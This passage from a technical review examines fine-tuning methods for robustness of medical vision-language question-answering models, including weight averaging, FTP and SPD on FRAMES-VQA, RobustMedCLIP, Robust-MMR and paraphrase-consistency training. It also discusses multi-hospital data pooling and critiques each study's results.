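|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| After full fine-tuning | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Average of the two sets of weights | 86.8% | 76.9% |

Averaging θ₀ and θ₁ works because θ₁ began as θ₀, and accuracy stays high along the straight line between them. Averaging two networks that started from different random weights usually gives a useless model.

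Wortsman and colleagues also found that in-distribution accuracy is a poor guide to choosing the learning rate. Two rates gave ImageNet scores that differed by no more than 0.3 points, but accuracy on shifted data differed by up to 8 points. This adds to the earlier doubt about the comparison by Kahl and colleagues, who chose settings by average validation score.

### What carries over to models that write answers

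A VLM that generates text starts clinical fine-tuning with an output layer already trained to turn its internal vectors into word probabilities, and fine-tuning keeps the same objective. LoRA also starts with a correction of zero. Early damage should therefore be milder than in Kumar and colleagues' classifiers, although training on a narrow set of cases can still change some features and not others. In LLaVA-Med, only the projection started untrained, and the developers took a similar precaution by training it alone first.

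Weight averaging carries over more easily, because it needs only two sets of weights with the same shape. With LoRA it takes a particularly simple form:

(1 − λ)W + λ(W + (α/r)BA) = W + λ(α/r)BA.

Averaging with λ = 0.5 halves the LoRA correction, so a developer can try several values of λ without retraining. For (IA)³, the same averaging moves each scaling factor halfway back to 1. Prompt tuning has no direct equivalent because the original model has no prompt vectors to average with.

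Some evidence suggests that language models can still write usable text after their weights are averaged. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) reports that combining weights from early and late in supervised fine-tuning improved results on mathematics problems, particularly when the model could make several attempts. The experiment did not involve images or a change of hospital. Averaging also moves the model back towards its starting point, which helps only if the starting model can already do part of the task.

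### FRAMES-VQA

*FRAMES-VQA* tested both remedies on question answering, along with two newer methods that limit how much the weights can change. The researchers fine-tuned PaliGemma, a three-billion-parameter VLM from Google, on 443,752 questions from VQAv2 and then tested it on nine other general VQA datasets. None of the ten datasets is medical.

Six of the nine are "near" shifts, which mostly alter one aspect of VQAv2. Some remove objects from the photographs, some rephrase the questions, and one changes which answers are common. The other three are "far" shifts, with images and questions from different sources. Their questions are about text within images, photographs that users took, and facts the image does not show.

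The two newer methods are Fast Trainable Projection (FTP) and Selective Projection Decay (SPD). Both can pull a layer's weights back towards their original values:

θ̃ = θ₀ + (θ − θ₀)/max(1, ‖θ − θ₀‖/γ).

If a layer has moved four times as far as the limit γ allows, this step keeps a quarter of the change. FTP learns a limit for each layer during training. SPD restrains a layer only when the next update would oppose the layer's overall change so far, and leaves other layers unrestrained.

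The table shows accuracy with LoRA at rank 8. The last column is the average over all nine shifted datasets.

| Method | VQAv2 | Near shifts | Far shifts | All shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 54.4% | 45.7% | 20.1% | 37.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 86.3% | 75.1% | 37.8% | 62.6% |
| Output layer only | 78.2% | 67.4% | 30.2% | 55.0% |
| Output layer first | 86.0% | 73.4% | 31.2% | 59.3% |
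| Weight averaging | 71.4% | 63.3% | 33.9% | 53.5% |
| FTP | 81.8% | 72.3% | 42.0% | 62.2% |
| SPD | 87.4% | 75.9% | 38.9% | 63.6% |

Both older remedies did worse than ordinary fine-tuning. Training the output layer first could add little because the model's output layer already worked. Fine-tuning had improved performance on every shifted dataset, so weight averaging, which moved the model halfway back to the original (λ = 0.5), lost much of the gain. The researchers tested no other value of λ, and one closer to 1 would have lost less.

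SPD was the best method overall, but it beat ordinary fine-tuning by only 0.9 points, and the published scores have no error margins. FTP gained 4.2 points on far shifts but lost 4.5 points on VQAv2. To decide whether that trade-off is worthwhile, a hospital would need to know how different its cases will be from the fine-tuning data.

The gains were larger when all of PaliGemma's weights were fine-tuned. In an experiment with a tenth of the data, full fine-tuning averaged 49.3% on the shifted datasets, compared with 53.7% for FTP and 53.4% for SPD. With LoRA on LLaVA-7B, a model closer to those in SURE-VQA, SPD raised the average from 49.6% to 51.3%, but FTP lowered it to 47.7%. The researchers describe both methods as relatively robust in these extra tests, but that is not true of FTP on LLaVA.

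Without fine-tuning, LLaVA-7B scored only 3.3% on VQAv2. Much of this failure may come from answering in full sentences, because the scoring gives credit only for answers that match what people wrote. Averaging would bring back some of those full-sentence answers, which could explain why it cut LLaVA's score on shifted data from 49.6% to 32.0%.

Averaging the original model's weights with the fine-tuned ones may help more on some of the medical splits. For example, LLaVA 1.6 did far better on OVQA's closed-ended organ-system questions before fine-tuning than after LoRA or full fine-tuning. Averaging might recover part of that loss, and it would be easy to test for anyone who still has both sets of weights.

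*FRAMES-VQA* also measures how far each dataset lies from the training data. For a test case with the vector z, the Mahalanobis distance is

S(z) = √[(z − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ)],

where μ is the average training vector and Σ describes how the training vectors spread around it. With a single number per case, this would be the distance from the mean in standard deviations. The researchers calculated separate distances for images, questions and the two combined. After ordinary fine-tuning, the combined distance had a correlation of −0.78 with accuracy across the datasets.

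A hospital could calculate this distance without labelling any cases, but the correlation doesn't prove that distance caused the errors. The correlation was just as strong (−0.80) before fine-tuning, so the distant datasets may simply be harder. Questions also changed more than images in this benchmark. Among the most distant cases, 46% combined an unfamiliar question with a familiar image, while only 10% combined a familiar question with an unfamiliar image. A move to another hospital could easily change the images more than the questions.

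### Few-shot adaptation of an image encoder

Imam and colleagues' method, RobustMedCLIP, adapts BiomedCLIP's image encoder with LoRA at rank 16. It is trained on 1% to 10% of the clean images from each of several datasets, covering blood cells, breast scans, chest X-rays, retinal photographs and retinal cross-sections. The model classifies an image by comparing it with written descriptions of the classes, so it does not answer open-ended questions. The test used only artificial shifts: seven kinds of corruption, such as noise, motion blur and pixelation, at five strengths.

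On one set of blood-cell images, RobustMedCLIP scored 80.1% on clean images and 42.7% on corrupted ones, compared with 8.6% and 8.3% for the original BiomedCLIP. The adapted model is far more useful on corrupted images, although its relative robustness (corrupted score divided by clean score) is lower, at 0.53 against 0.96.

This comparison mainly shows the benefit of training on the task, because the competing models were not fine-tuned on these datasets. More training data did not always improve accuracy on corrupted images. Raising the share of blood-cell images from 7% to 10% increased accuracy on clean images from 73.3% to 80.1% but reduced accuracy on corrupted images from 44.8% to 42.7%.

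Adaptation seemed to do harm on retinal photographs, where RobustMedCLIP fell from 79.4% to 71.6% under corruption while ordinary CLIP stayed at about 78% to 79%. But always choosing the more common of the two classes would apparently score 79.1%, so CLIP may have been stable only because it nearly always gave the same answer.

Imam and colleagues argue that variety in the training data matters more than quantity. They trained on different amounts of data but did not compare a varied training set with a uniform one of the same size, so their experiments do not test this claim.

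### Pre-training with damaged inputs

Filvantorkaman and Piri (2026), in *Robust Pre-Training of Medical Vision-and-Language Models*, try to make models more robust before fine-tuning. Their method, Robust-MMR, pre-trains a model on about 300,000 captioned medical images, mostly from publications. It alters the images' contrast, adds noise and hides regions, and it removes or replaces parts of the captions. The model has to reconstruct the missing parts of the image and caption, using each to help with the other.

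The training loss has four parts:

L = λ₁L_image + λ₂L_text + λ₃‖Zᵢ − Zⱼ‖² + λ₄(‖Z − Z_v‖² + ‖Z − Z_l‖²).

The first two measure reconstruction errors. The third brings together the vectors of two cases from different sources whose clinical content seems similar. The fourth makes the vectors from the image alone (Z_v) and the text alone (Z_l) resemble the combined vector Z, so that the model can still work if one input is poor.

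After fine-tuning on VQA-RAD, the model scored 83.3% on the ordinary test and 78.9% on what Filvantorkaman and Piri call a cross-domain test. The best older system scored 83.2% and 75.1%. Filvantorkaman and Piri don't clearly define the cross-domain split for VQA-RAD, so it is hard to tell what kind of shift the model's smaller drop reflects. In a second table, they report 80.4% for the same model on the standard test data, without explaining the difference from 83.3%. The competing VQA systems also predate models like LLaVA-Med.

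Filvantorkaman and Piri's comparison of versions of their own model is easier to interpret. With noisy images and shortened text, accuracy on VQA-RAD was 69.1% with ordinary reconstruction, 71.8% with stronger damage during pre-training, 73.9% with the third part of the loss added, and 75.6% with all four. However, the noise and shortening were artificial and closely resembled the damage used in pre-training, and Filvantorkaman and Piri acknowledge that their tests may not capture real clinical variation. Their approach also requires large-scale pre-training, which a hospital with a few thousand local questions could not do.

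### Training on reworded questions

In *Knowing or Guessing?*, Jiang and colleagues tried to make LLaVA-Med give the same answer however a question is worded. GPT-4o, with help from two medical models, rewrote each training question in three ways: by changing words, restructuring the sentence, or expressing the meaning differently. The method then combines two losses. The "consistency" loss adds up the ordinary answer loss for the original question and its three rewordings. The contrastive loss works on the model's internal vectors:

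−log { exp(sim(h, h⁺)/τ) / [exp(sim(h, h⁺)/τ) + Σⱼ exp(sim(h, hⱼ⁻)/τ)] }.

h is the vector for the original question with its image, h⁺ is the vector for a rewording, and each hⱼ⁻ comes from a different question. Minimising this loss moves h closer to h⁺ and further from each hⱼ⁻.

The table gives closed-ended accuracy on reworded questions for the version of LLaVA-Med built on the Phi-2 language model.

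| Training | VQA-RAD | SLAKE | PathVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions only | 63.9% | 71.9% | 64.1% |
| Consistency loss only | 65.0% | 73.5% | 64.9% |
| Contrastive loss added, no consistency loss | 74.6% | 74.6% | 70.0% |
| Both losses | 81.4% | 82.7% | 82.8% |

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the reworded questions gave exactly the same scores as the consistency loss alone. This makes sense because the consistency loss only adds training questions and never compares the model's answers with one another. Varied wording alone therefore raised scores by only about one point. The large gains appeared when training also used the contrastive loss, and doubling the number of rewordings then added less than one point.

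The combined method also improved accuracy on the original SLAKE questions, from 86.5% to 88.5%. Jiang and colleagues report a 50% improvement in consistency, but neither of their two measures of how much answers vary fell by more than 30%.

The images, patients and imaging types stayed the same in this test. The reworded questions were artificial, and the same process produced them for both training and testing. Clinicians may phrase questions in ways that GPT-4o does not, and a model that recognises paraphrases could still fail on images from an unfamiliar scanner.

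### Training on the final answer alone

Some proposals add extra steps or objectives to fine-tuning in the hope of better medical reasoning. Li, Hao and Liu (2026), in *Objective-Aligned Direct Answer SFT for Robust Multi-Frame Medical VQA*, compared several of these with plain training on the correct answer. They used MedFrameQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that each involve several images. The plain method applies LoRA to the last eight layers of MedGemma 1.5's language model and minimises

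L = −log P(correct answer | images, question, options).

Plain answer training on 1,187 questions raised accuracy on 1,024 held-out questions from 45.2% to 51.5%, averaged over five random seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Adding training on difficult wrong answers reduced the average to 46.3% and raised the standard deviation to 6.9 points. A staged version of answer training also scored 51.5%, so the results support keeping the objective simple more than they support one particular training method.

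Li and colleagues use "robust" in their title to mean stable across seeds and small changes in the training setup. They tested no distribution shift, artificial or real, so their result doesn't show that direct-answer training would hold up with different patients or at another hospital. The result is still relevant to tests of distribution shift, because a method whose score varies by seven points between seeds can look robust or fragile by chance.

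Training only on answers can also remove other abilities. *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?* (2026) describes a model that improved sharply on SLAKE's questions after such fine-tuning but could no longer mark the relevant part of an image. When asked to draw a box around it, the model gave no usable coordinates in any of 418 cases and wrote phrases such as "Left Lung" instead. Testing only its answers would have missed this loss. Adding a modest amount of training on locations preserved the model's ability to both answer questions and mark locations.

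### More varied training data

Kahl and colleagues advise developers to vary the training data, especially the questions, so that a model gains less from learning each question's usual answer. They suggest tracking progress with the no-image baseline, which should score poorly on a good dataset.

The results above support part of this advice. No fine-tuning method in *FRAMES-VQA* made a large difference with LoRA, and none of the four medical proposals has shown a clear benefit under a well-defined real shift. But Jiang and colleagues' experiment suggests that rewording the same questions is not enough, because the answers stay as predictable as before. New questions about the same image can require the model to look at something else in it.

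Adding training data from another hospital can make a model perform worse. In *When More is Less*, Compton and Zhang (2023) trained chest X-ray classifiers on combinations of four public datasets and nine labels. They measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy for whichever group the model handles worst. In 43% of settings, a model trained on data from two hospitals had lower worst-group accuracy than one trained on data from a single hospital, even though the test covered both hospitals and the added data made the training set more like the test set.

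Compton and Zhang attribute this to the kind of false cue that Zech and colleagues found, in which a model trained on images pooled from different hospitals predicts disease using signs of which hospital an image came from.

For VQA, removing the cue means giving each question the same mix of answers at every source:

P(A | Q, S) = P(A | Q),

where S is the hospital. Doing this by discarding cases can be expensive. To reduce Mount Sinai's pneumonia rate from 34.2% to the NIH's 1.2%, a developer would have to drop about 98% of its pneumonia cases. Compton and Zhang found that balancing sometimes removed the false cue and improved performance, but not always. Balancing the answers across hospitals also leaves other shortcuts in place, such as a link between portable X-ray machines and serious illness within one hospital.

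Adding data from the second hospital did no such harm in the other 57% of settings, so their finding is a reason to choose and check added data carefully, not to avoid it. Their models were also classifiers, and a VLM with extensive pre-training might respond differently. A fair test would fine-tune the same VLM on 10,000 questions from one hospital, on 10,000 split between two hospitals, and on 10,000 split the same way but with balanced answers, then compare the three models at a third hospital. Keeping the total constant would separate the effect of more varied data from the effect of more data.
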